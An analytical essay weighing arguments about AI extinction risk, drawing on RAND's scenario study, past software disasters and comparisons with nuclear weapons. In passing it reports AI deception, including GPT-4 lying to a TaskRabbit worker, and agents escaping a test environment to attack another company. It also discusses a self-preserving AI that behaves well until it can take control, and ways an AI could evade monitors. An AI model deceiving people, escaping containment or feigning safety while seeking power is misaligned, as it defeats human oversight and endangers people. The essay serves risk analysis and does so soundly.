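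Researchers who take the danger seriously have noticed the same gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), an attempt to trace step by step how AI disasters could happen, acknowledges that discussion of sudden loss of control has tended to neglect concrete scenarios. Its own scenario covers the last stage in one sentence, in which a capable AI with the wrong goals carries out plans that lead to extinction. Mueller wants to know how such plans would cause extinction.

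The usual reply is that we are not safe just because we don't know what method an AI would use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that one critic, Fearon, seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can yet conceive of it, and responds that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People who make this reply often give the example of a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster, who can safely predict the result without being able to predict the moves.

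The chess comparison is fair up to a point, but both players start with sixteen pieces, and Mueller objects that an AI starts with none. A grandmaster with only a king would lose to most beginners, however well he played. The risk therefore depends on how many ways of acting in the physical world people have already given AI, and how easily it could acquire more.

### Machines that people had already connected

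Software has been injuring people and breaking equipment for decades. Three well-documented cases, none of which involved AI, show how.

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold in the 1980s. It could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only with the target in place. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits that blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong position, but the Therac-25 relied on software for that check.

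Between 1985 and 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave massive overdoses to six people, at least three of whom died as a result. In one 1986 case in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program did not register it. The machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way and gave the patient roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose. He died five months later. The Therac-20 had the same programming error, but on that machine it had only blown fuses.

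Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, was a deliberate attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control system had no connection to the internet, so people probably carried the program in on USB sticks, knowingly or not. Stuxnet made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and it probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. It also infected some 100,000 computers around the world but did almost no harm to them, because its programmers wrote it to attack only equipment arranged like that at Natanz.

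The deadliest case involved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose larger engines tended to lift its nose in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots, whom Boeing had not told about MCAS, kept pulling it up. All 189 people on board died.

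Pilots had heard of MCAS by March 2019, when the same fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew followed Boeing's advice and cut the power to the motor MCAS was using to move the tail surface. But the plane was flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died in the crash.

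These cases answer part of Mueller's argument. Intelligence does not provide effectors, but people routinely connect software to them because software is more useful when it controls something. None of the three programs needed its own body or any intelligence to cause harm. The cases also weaken the assurance that programmers can fix whatever goes wrong, since someone must first know what the problem is. The operators at Natanz saw normal readings, and the operator in Tyler saw an error code that the manual did not explain and a reading that indicated too small a dose.

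Mueller would leave each use of AI to the specialists who already regulate that field, such as the American drug regulator for medicine. Aviation is a fair test of this approach because few industries have stricter rules. American regulators had certified the 737 MAX. After the first crash, they estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed, and they let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded all of the nearly 400 aircraft, and Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors. Regulators and Boeing did learn from the mistake, but only after 346 people had died, and no one could learn that way from a mistake that killed everyone.

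However, none of these incidents came close to a global scale. Only eleven Therac-25 machines were in use, and each could injure only one patient at a time. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of one plant, and the result was useless against most others. The 737 MAX fault was in every aircraft of the type but had no effect until a sensor failed. In each case, the harm depended on what the machine could do, how many machines ran the same code, and how soon people stopped them.

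All three of those could change. Broad and Metz report the worry that companies will connect AI systems to power grids, stock markets and weapons. A RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The world's factories already contain more than four million robots, but most are bolted to the floor. According to the paper, the benefits of robots are expected to outweigh the risks in most settings, and existing security practices could reduce the danger if people apply them properly. RAND also ran an exercise about an imagined AI in control of robots, drones, water and power supplies, but an imagined scenario is not evidence that anything like it can happen.

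### People as effectors

An AI without robots might act through people by paying them, deceiving them or persuading them that its cause is right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, told Scripps News that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. He finds it easy to imagine a much more capable system tricking a scientist into making and releasing a dangerous virus. *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, an essay by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, adds that an AI could hire people with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges.

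People do act on false instructions. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died within the hour. Both women said they thought they were playing a prank for a television show. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which all the other participants were computer-generated imitations of colleagues.

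In those cases the deceivers were human. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4, with researchers' help during a test, had persuaded a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a picture puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

A small errand is much easier to arrange this way than a large project. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in biology, compared making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one piece out of place can make everything collapse. A dupe who does not know what he is making will also not know why it failed. And each additional helper may become suspicious. If each of n people independently has a probability p of realising what is going on and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

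(1 − p)ⁿ

If each helper independently has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a plan, the plan stays secret 95 per cent of the time with one helper, about 36 per cent with 20, and about 0.6 per cent with 100.

The formula probably makes large conspiracies look harder than they are, because people's suspicions are not independent. A good cover story can satisfy everyone at once. Most people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know they were building an atomic bomb, and they had little reason to ask, since their government was paying them and the country was at war. An AI that controlled a respectable company might have a similar advantage. But a few thousand people on the project did know, and they were the ones who solved the problems.

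So Mueller's fifth premise is false if it means that nobody can say how an AI might get any effectors. It is much stronger as the claim that nobody has shown how an AI could get enough of them to overpower humanity. Showing that would require working out how much is enough.

### RAND's attempt to refute its own hypothesis

RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to do this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then looked for a single convincing scenario, which would refute the hypothesis, although failing to find one would not prove it.

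Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that the team examined three dangers many people already consider existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. For each one, they asked what it would take to kill every human being, rather than only cause civilisation to collapse, and then what an AI would have to do to bring that about.

**Nuclear war.** The team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or an AI might gain unauthorised control of the systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that the researchers thought safeguards prevent AI from causing a launch "at present", but that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or broke into it.

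They ruled out extinction mainly because, Vermeer writes, some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. If the warheads were spread evenly over the Earth's land, each would have to cover about 12,400 square kilometres, but a typical modern warhead flattens buildings over less than 100 square kilometres. Fallout and cold would reach much further, but the team calculated that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and that even explosions over the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

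In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet named two threats that could lead to human extinction within 75 years: nuclear war, with the famine that would follow it, and malicious use of AI, particularly to make biological weapons. The commission thought both unlikely, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* and Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). It differs from RAND on whether a nuclear war could kill the last survivors. Famine could kill billions, but to cause extinction it would also have to kill people with stored food and those who live by fishing far from the war.

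**Disease.** Vermeer's team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. Communities that had cut themselves off would be hard to reach. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's report as saying that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

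**Climate.** The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere for people to live. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

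Vermeer's team expected to find no route to extinction, but found one that looked physically sufficient and another that they could not exclude. They remained sceptical about whether anyone could carry out such a plan, concluding that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that anyone who attempted one would face severe constraints.

### How many people would survive a 99.99 per cent lethal disease?

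Vermeer illustrates the difficulty with a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of humanity. Of 8.2 billion people, one in ten thousand would survive:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

He estimates that it would take at least a few thousand people to eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of people to leave only 4,000. That is about 200 times fewer survivors than the first disease would leave, even though the two percentages are almost the same.

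The calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease. If i is the share of people it infects and d is the share of those who die, the number of survivors is

S = N × (1 − i × d)

where N is the world's population. Suppose that the disease still kills 99.99 per cent of its victims but that one person in a hundred never catches it. Then i is 0.99, and about 83 million people survive. Making the disease deadlier hardly helps. Even if it killed every single person it infected, 82 million would be left. Past a certain point, whether humanity survives depends on who stays out of reach and hardly at all on how lethal the disease is.

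The influenza pandemic of 1918 provides some evidence that isolated people can avoid infection. The governor of American Samoa closed the islands to ships, and no one there died of the disease. Officials in Western Samoa, about a hundred kilometres away, let a ship from New Zealand dock, and about a fifth of the people there died.

Even if some people survived the first wave, the species might still die out. If the 820,000 survivors were scattered at random, a city of ten million would have a thousand of them, but nine out of ten villages of a thousand people would have none. Many survivors would be alone, without electricity, medicine or anyone who knew how to farm. According to the RAND report, such a population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and an attacker might combine methods so that no single one had to be so thorough. However, the survivors would not be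 scattered at random. Many would live together on islands, on ships or in remote settlements, because isolation had saved them.

An attacker would therefore have to find and kill these groups after society had collapsed. By then, the authors write, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down", so an AI that had killed nearly everyone would probably lose its electricity before it could kill the rest.

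### Four things an AI would need

From the three scenarios Vermeer's team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

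The researchers concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of these four were missing. Three of them closely resemble Mueller's effectors, supplies and social control. Mueller infers that the fear is a fallacy, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The four items on the list are connected in practice, so they don't give humanity four separate safeguards. An AI that can persuade people can get them to give it access to machines, and people with the right machines can build it a power supply. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is more optimistic, arguing that there would be natural checkpoints before a rogue AI could overcome all the physical constraints. That seems reasonable if the AI acquires its powers gradually and in the open, which the third item on the list is meant to prevent.

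The first item is the most disputed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophe could happen without an explicit intention to harm anyone, through badly specified goals, failures within organisations or competition between them. People have wiped out other species without intending to. The dodo died out after sailors hunted it for food and the pigs and rats they brought to Mauritius ate its eggs.

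Vermeer would presumably answer that the dodo lived on one island and could not organise, whereas eight billion people would notice that something was killing them and react. On this view, only an adversary that intended to kill everyone could succeed. This is a good answer as long as people can still react. If an AI had already taken control of industry and defence, it might destroy what people need to live in pursuit of another goal, and nobody could stop it. Extinction would therefore require intent in the scenarios that RAND studied, which all start with humans in charge, but it might not once humans have lost control.

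The last item gives sceptics one of their best arguments. In a version recorded in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down both sides' statements into chains of reasoning, AI systems cannot sustain or reproduce themselves without human infrastructure, and superintelligence will probably arrive before they can. If civilisation collapsed, the AI would therefore fail too, and some people would outlive it.

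This is a strong argument against extinction in the near future, but it is less reassuring than it seems. It does not rule out a catastrophe, because an AI that is following a terrorist's orders, or that puts no value on its own survival, has no reason to avoid destroying its power supply. An AI that did value its survival would have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed people, so its good behaviour in the meantime would be poor evidence that it was safe.

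### Does taking control require killing many people?

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND should have asked how an AI could gain control, rather than how it could kill everyone. It argues that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. By this reckoning, gaining control required killing about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI might likewise defeat humanity by showing that resistance was pointless, or by manipulating the media so that few people thought of resisting. It could then kill everyone by any means, over any length of time.

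The number is less informative than it looks because it omits some two thousand Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting and, more importantly, the German army, which was already in the country and could occupy it. Bombing alone often fails to force a surrender. Between September 1940 and May 1941, German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, about seven times the Dutch proportion, but Britain fought on. To force a surrender as Germany did at Rotterdam, an AI would need something that could do the work of an army.

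The occupation that followed supports the Observatory better than the surrender does. The Germans governed the Netherlands with a fairly small staff because most Dutch officials stayed in their jobs. The occupiers used the detailed population registers those officials kept to deport and murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Controlling the country let them kill on a scale that would have been much harder from outside, and many of the people who made the system work did not want that result.

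One reader of the essay objected that the Observatory had changed the subject, since RAND deliberately limited its study to methods of causing extinction. Vermeer could add that an AI in power would still have to meet all four of his requirements, including the objective, the physical means and the ability to do without people. That is correct, but control would make the physical means and the ability to do without people far easier to acquire. It would also remove the greatest difficulty in the disease scenario, which was finding isolated survivors before the electricity failed, because an AI in power would not face that deadline.

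Loss of control could also be gradual. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, said at a discussion reported by The Debrief that the risk he worries about "isn't a sudden, immediate event". RAND's calculations show that an AI could not easily kill everyone in one campaign against people who still run the world, but they do not cover how hard it would be for an AI to reach a position where it no longer had to fight.

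### Warheads and greenhouse gases

The Breakthrough Journal, whose writers are sceptics themselves, finds RAND's reasoning inconsistent. The RAND team ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few warheads exist, assuming that their number was fixed. But in the climate scenario, it allowed an AI to commandeer industry in secret and produce enormous quantities of gas. An AI that could do that could presumably also make more warheads.

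The world's stock of nuclear warheads can grow. It was about 70,000 in 1986, nearly six times as large as today. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange with present arsenals, but would be much more likely if rapid technological progress made arsenals many times bigger. The paper also reports that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s.

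RAND would probably answer that the two kinds of production differ. Warheads need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make and which inspectors and intelligence agencies watch closely. Greenhouse gases come from ordinary chemical plants and accumulate in the atmosphere. This explains why the team might treat the cases differently, but it does not make the climate scenario easy to carry out in secret.

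Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. RAND's scenario requires a few hundred million tonnes of gas. Even if an AI spread the work over ten years, it would have to make about 30 million tonnes a year, and a leak of 0.1% would exceed the CFC-11 increase. The illegal emissions had gone on for several years before anyone reported them, but they fell once governments knew where to look.

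The climate scenario is weaker than its place in the report suggests. The physics may be sufficient for extinction, but it is hard to believe the effort could stay secret while people still run factories and measure the air. The Breakthrough Journal argues more broadly that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. RAND's finding on nuclear war is compatible with billions of deaths.

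### Routes that nobody has listed

RAND examined three known dangers, and its critics say a superintelligence might use a fourth. Someone who surveyed the known threats in 1925, for example, would have left out nuclear weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory compares RAND's method to looking inside a much smarter mind and predicting what it will do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions self-copying machines, of the kind chemists and engineers have long argued about, and swarms of beetle-sized drones.

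The critics are logically right that three failed routes to extinction do not prove it impossible, even though one successful route would prove it possible. RAND never promised to prove extinction impossible, because it chose a hypothesis that it could only refute or fail to refute. But the critics' objection gives little reason to be confident that extinction is possible. Readers of the Observatory's essay asked for a concrete counterexample, and one noted that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. If unnamed methods count as evidence, no finding about a named method could ever lower anyone's estimate of the danger.

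RAND's four requirements are more robust than its choice of three threats, because they apply to most methods that nobody has thought of yet. An AI with an unknown weapon would still have to build it, which takes physical access and probably human help, and avoid being stopped before the weapon is ready. The main exception is a weapon that spreads and kills by itself once released, since the AI that made it would not have to survive. Among known threats, a contagious disease comes closest to this, but isolated communities would still be hard to infect.

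Vermeer thinks people value the benefits of AI too much to give them up over a highly uncertain danger, so he does not call for a halt to its development. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach and considers it irresponsible. Most of Vermeer's measures would take away means of mass harm that people or AI might misuse, so they are worth having whoever is right about AI. They would do little against an unforeseen method of causing harm, or against an AI that people had already given control of such means.

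## How AI compares with nuclear weapons, pathogens, aircraft and electricity

Vermeer's measures would guard against older dangers that AI might set off. Many people go further and treat AI itself as a danger of the same kind, expecting it to behave like whichever older technology it reminds them of. A September 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, mentions comparisons with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things.

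A reference class is the group of past cases used to judge a new one. If 8 in every 100 drivers aged 19 crashed last year, an insurer might give a new 19-year-old customer an 8 per cent chance of crashing this year. But she may live in a quiet village and drive an old, slow car, and drivers like that may crash less. The insurer can resolve this by looking up thousands of people who share all these features, but nobody can look up thousands of earlier AIs.

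The technology people compare AI with therefore often determines their conclusion. Someone who compares it with electricity will expect decades of gradual change, many small accidents and rules that slowly improve. Someone who has nuclear weapons in mind will expect secrecy, a race between states and perhaps one irreversible mistake. Both can feel confident without having looked at any facts about AI.

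Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any reference class can be used to estimate the danger of AI. In "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they argue that a well-grounded probability requires either similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. They still compare AI with electricity to predict how fast people will adopt it, which is more defensible because there are many past cases of people adopting a new technology and none of an AI catastrophe.

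It helps to compare AI with other technologies one feature at a time, and to consider what causes each feature. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly largely because fissile material is scarce. That history is a guide to how AI will spread only if AI depends on something equally scarce.

### Nine features

"Pathogens" here means viruses and bacteria that could cause an epidemic.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Aircraft | Electricity | AI |
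|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of destructive energy | The weapon itself | The victim's own cells | Fuel, speed and height | Generators | Whatever machines or people act on its output |
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Samples, equipment and skill | Engines and specialised parts | Few | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Cost of another copy | About the same as the last | Almost nothing | Often over $100 million for an airliner | High for a power station | Almost nothing for the file, more to run it |
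| Who can have it | Nine states so far | States, laboratories, perhaps small groups | Anyone with money and a licence | Nearly everyone | A few companies at the frontier, anyone a few months behind it |
| Can others detect it? | Usually | Often not | Yes | Yes | Large data centres yes, copies no |
| Can engineers test it to failure? | Yes, at a price | Not on people | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Defences | Deterrence more than interception | Vaccines and isolation, often late | Spare systems, maintenance, trained crews | Fuses, insulation, circuit breakers | Good in some places, poor in others |
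| Can people reverse the harm? | No | Seldom once it spreads | They can ground the fleet | They can cut the current | They can switch off a hosted model but not recall a published one |
| Do benefit and danger come from the same thing? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Very often |

The first row is relevant to the sceptics' point that software cannot explode. A one-megaton hydrogen bomb releases about 4 × 10¹⁵ joules, roughly a thousand times the energy in the 100 tonnes of fuel that a large airliner might carry. A file containing an AI model releases no energy, but neither does a vial of smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century by using its victims' own cells. AI resembles a pathogen in that the harm it can do depends on what it gets into.

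### A second bomb and a second model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. To get 25 kilograms at weapons grade for each bomb, a state needs about six tonnes of natural uranium and a year's work from some six thousand centrifuges of the early type that Stuxnet attacked at Natanz.

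Now take an AI model with a trillion weights, the numerical settings that training produces. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive that costs around $100. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying them takes

(8 × 10¹² bits) / (10⁹ bits per second) = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours, and the original is still there afterwards.

Running the copy costs more. It would take two servers like the one in Roberts's calculation, which would cost about a million dollars at his prices, though anyone can rent that much computing power for tens of dollars an hour. Training such a model from scratch costs far more and takes thousands of advanced chips.

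In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. They argue that the techniques are widely known and that rivals can match the leading models within months. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments that restrict chips can slow a rival who wants to train a frontier model, but they can do much less about someone who already has a model's weights and only wants to run it.

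Pathogens are even cheaper to copy than AI models. If each person with a virus infects two others, a single case leads to about a billion new cases in the thirtieth round of infection, and nobody has to pay for them. A model spreads only if a person or an AI agent copies it to a machine with enough memory and someone pays for the electricity.

### Finding it, testing it and taking it back

Seismometers around the world detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton. Biological weapons are much easier to hide. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. AI is like both, because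 satellites can detect a data centre that draws as much power as a city but not a trained model stored on a drive.

Nuclear disarmament is also easier to verify than the deletion of an AI model. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and IAEA inspectors could later compare the uranium it had enriched with the uranium it still held. A government that claimed to have deleted a model could offer no comparable proof. Developers of open-weight models also cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them, even if someone later discovers a dangerous use.

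Aircraft engineers learn a lot by testing parts until they break. For example, they bend a new wing until it snaps. Regulations require the wing to bear one and a half times the heaviest load they expect in service. In 2006 the Airbus A380's wing broke slightly below that load, and Airbus strengthened it before any airline carried passengers on the aircraft.

AI developers also try to make their models fail before release, but the results are harder to trust than those from testing an aircraft wing. A wing meets a limited range of loads, while users can type anything into a model. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the makers of an early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and it behaved erratically in long ones. Unlike a wing, a model might also behave differently in a test than in use. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading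 models, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a wing.

Regulators have the most trouble with the last row of the table. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons need about 90 per cent. A country can therefore have nuclear electricity without bomb material, even though the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. With AI, there is often no such gap between harmless and harmful uses. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who asks a model for a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. A marketing department would ask for much the same email, and the request may contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

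### The nuclear comparison

The best case for comparing AI with nuclear weapons rests mainly on who controls them. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. War on the Rocks points out that the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also make decisions, as individuals, that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm would come later, when malicious users misused a released model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the head of an AI company answers mainly to investors.

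*The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (Andreas Kluth, 2026) uses Cold War game theory to examine the AI race between companies and between countries. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two rivals would both be better off if they slowed down together, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and both die if neither swerves. The worst result for a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to be the only one who slows down, whereas in Chicken it is that neither does. A company that expects its rival to keep racing should therefore race in the first game and slow down in the second.

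Kluth thinks the AI race is more like Chicken than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether Chicken fits depends on how bad the outcome would be if nobody backed down. American and Soviet leaders both knew what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, but the players in the AI race disagree about how bad the outcome would be. An executive who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will believe he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and will race, even if he is wrong.

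The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on custody. The American armed forces use the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. AI companies, by contrast, try to get their products to as many people as possible. War on the Rocks argues that surety is much easier for warheads than for advanced models, citing the OpenAI agents that got out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. Kluth adds that the scorpions, prisoners and drivers in the old thought experiments all stood for humans who controlled a technology, whereas an AI might become a player itself. The nuclear comparison may therefore make AI sound too easy to control, though it may also exaggerate AI's destructive power, since no model can flatten a city by itself.

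People also draw opposing policy conclusions from the comparison with nuclear weapons. Those who want restraint propose an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. In 2024, a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI before China did.

In October 2023 TIME published an objection from safety engineering, the discipline that keeps nuclear plants from failing. Its argument goes as follows:

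1. In a nuclear plant, small failures can combine into a disaster, so regulators set strict rules for every component, down to the concrete.
2. AI companies say that their future systems may be as dangerous as nuclear technology.
3. If they meant it, they would accept nuclear-style rules for today's systems, from which they expect to build the future ones.
4. In practice they have resisted much milder rules, such as the European Union's AI Act.
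5. So the comparison serves mainly to justify exclusive licences, or to draw attention away from harms that are already happening.

The principle that small failures can compound is sound. The article's example is the 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in North America and in which a tiny programming error played a part. But the article's conclusion is about the companies' sincerity, and people can warn insincerely of a real danger. If small failures do compound, that is a reason to worry more about AI, including its ordinary faults.

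The article also argues that physicists understood nuclear catastrophe in detail even during the Manhattan Project, while there is no scientific account of how or when an AI as capable as people would arise. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and author who teaches at Stanford, draws the same contrast in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He considers biological and perhaps nuclear war real existential risks that people understand, but calls AI "a made-up risk".

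AI has nothing like the equations of fission, which makes its danger hard to estimate but does not make it small. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Nobody then had a scientific account of how to build an atomic bomb, yet the first one exploded twelve years later. Rutherford's mistake is famous partly because it is unusual, however, and most dangers that nobody can explain never occur.

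### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to the nuclear comparison. Their April 2025 essay calls AI "normal", a word they also apply to electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that AI is trivial. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that decides its own future. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict what it will be like in the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

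The prediction starts from the gap between what laboratories develop and what the rest of the world uses. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and organisations change to suit it. Invention can happen much faster than the other three stages.

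Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly forty years factories got little extra output from electric power. At first many owners simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came after they rebuilt whole factories around production lines, with new layouts, different training and more freedom for workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to take decades for similar reasons. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

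"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is adopted even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. It draws on a review of about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as who is likely to commit a crime or neglect a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool built by the medical software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

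AI systems learn more slowly from practice when mistakes can kill people. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through trial and error, but took more than two decades because each trial had to be safe enough for real roads.

This is good evidence of how fast cautious organisations take up AI, but weak evidence about people who are not cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their May 2026 essay. They write that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption, so their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability. This matters a great deal for the comparison with electricity, because a hospital may need ten years to adopt a new AI system, while a criminal who wants to attack the hospital may need an afternoon. The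 original essay also leaves out military AI, where a comparison with nuclear weapons would be most natural.

### Power without intelligence

The second part of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis concerns control. They think the right thing to measure is "power", the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than "intelligence". A person today has much the same brain as a person of 50,000 years ago but far more power, because of tools and accumulated knowledge. This argument is close to Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob, though Narayanan and Kapoor use it to recommend a policy.

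Narayanan and Kapoor describe the path to disaster in two steps. First, an AI becomes more capable and gains power as a result. Then it uses that power in ways people cannot stop. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match people's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they would prevent AI systems from gaining much power.

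They propose controlling AI with methods from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when something breaks, and a circuit breaker stops it when a reading passes a set limit. Inspectors can audit an AI before and during use, and simpler, more reliable programs can monitor a more capable one. They do not want a person to approve every action, because people who have to approve thousands soon do so without looking. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of people's work.

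They also argue that a dangerous system would fail early. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it runs red lights and steals the clips. Its owners would switch it off, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. On this view, people give a system responsibility once it has behaved well when little is at stake. Market forces also help, they say, because a badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

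This works against clumsy systems, but much less well against one that behaves well until it has more power, because that system would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help detect it. They have some grounds for this, because researchers can inspect a model's internals, but nobody yet knows how reliable such inspection is. The Boeing 737 MAX also shows that market forces don't guarantee safety. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid a crash, yet the plane's software passed certification with a fatal fault.

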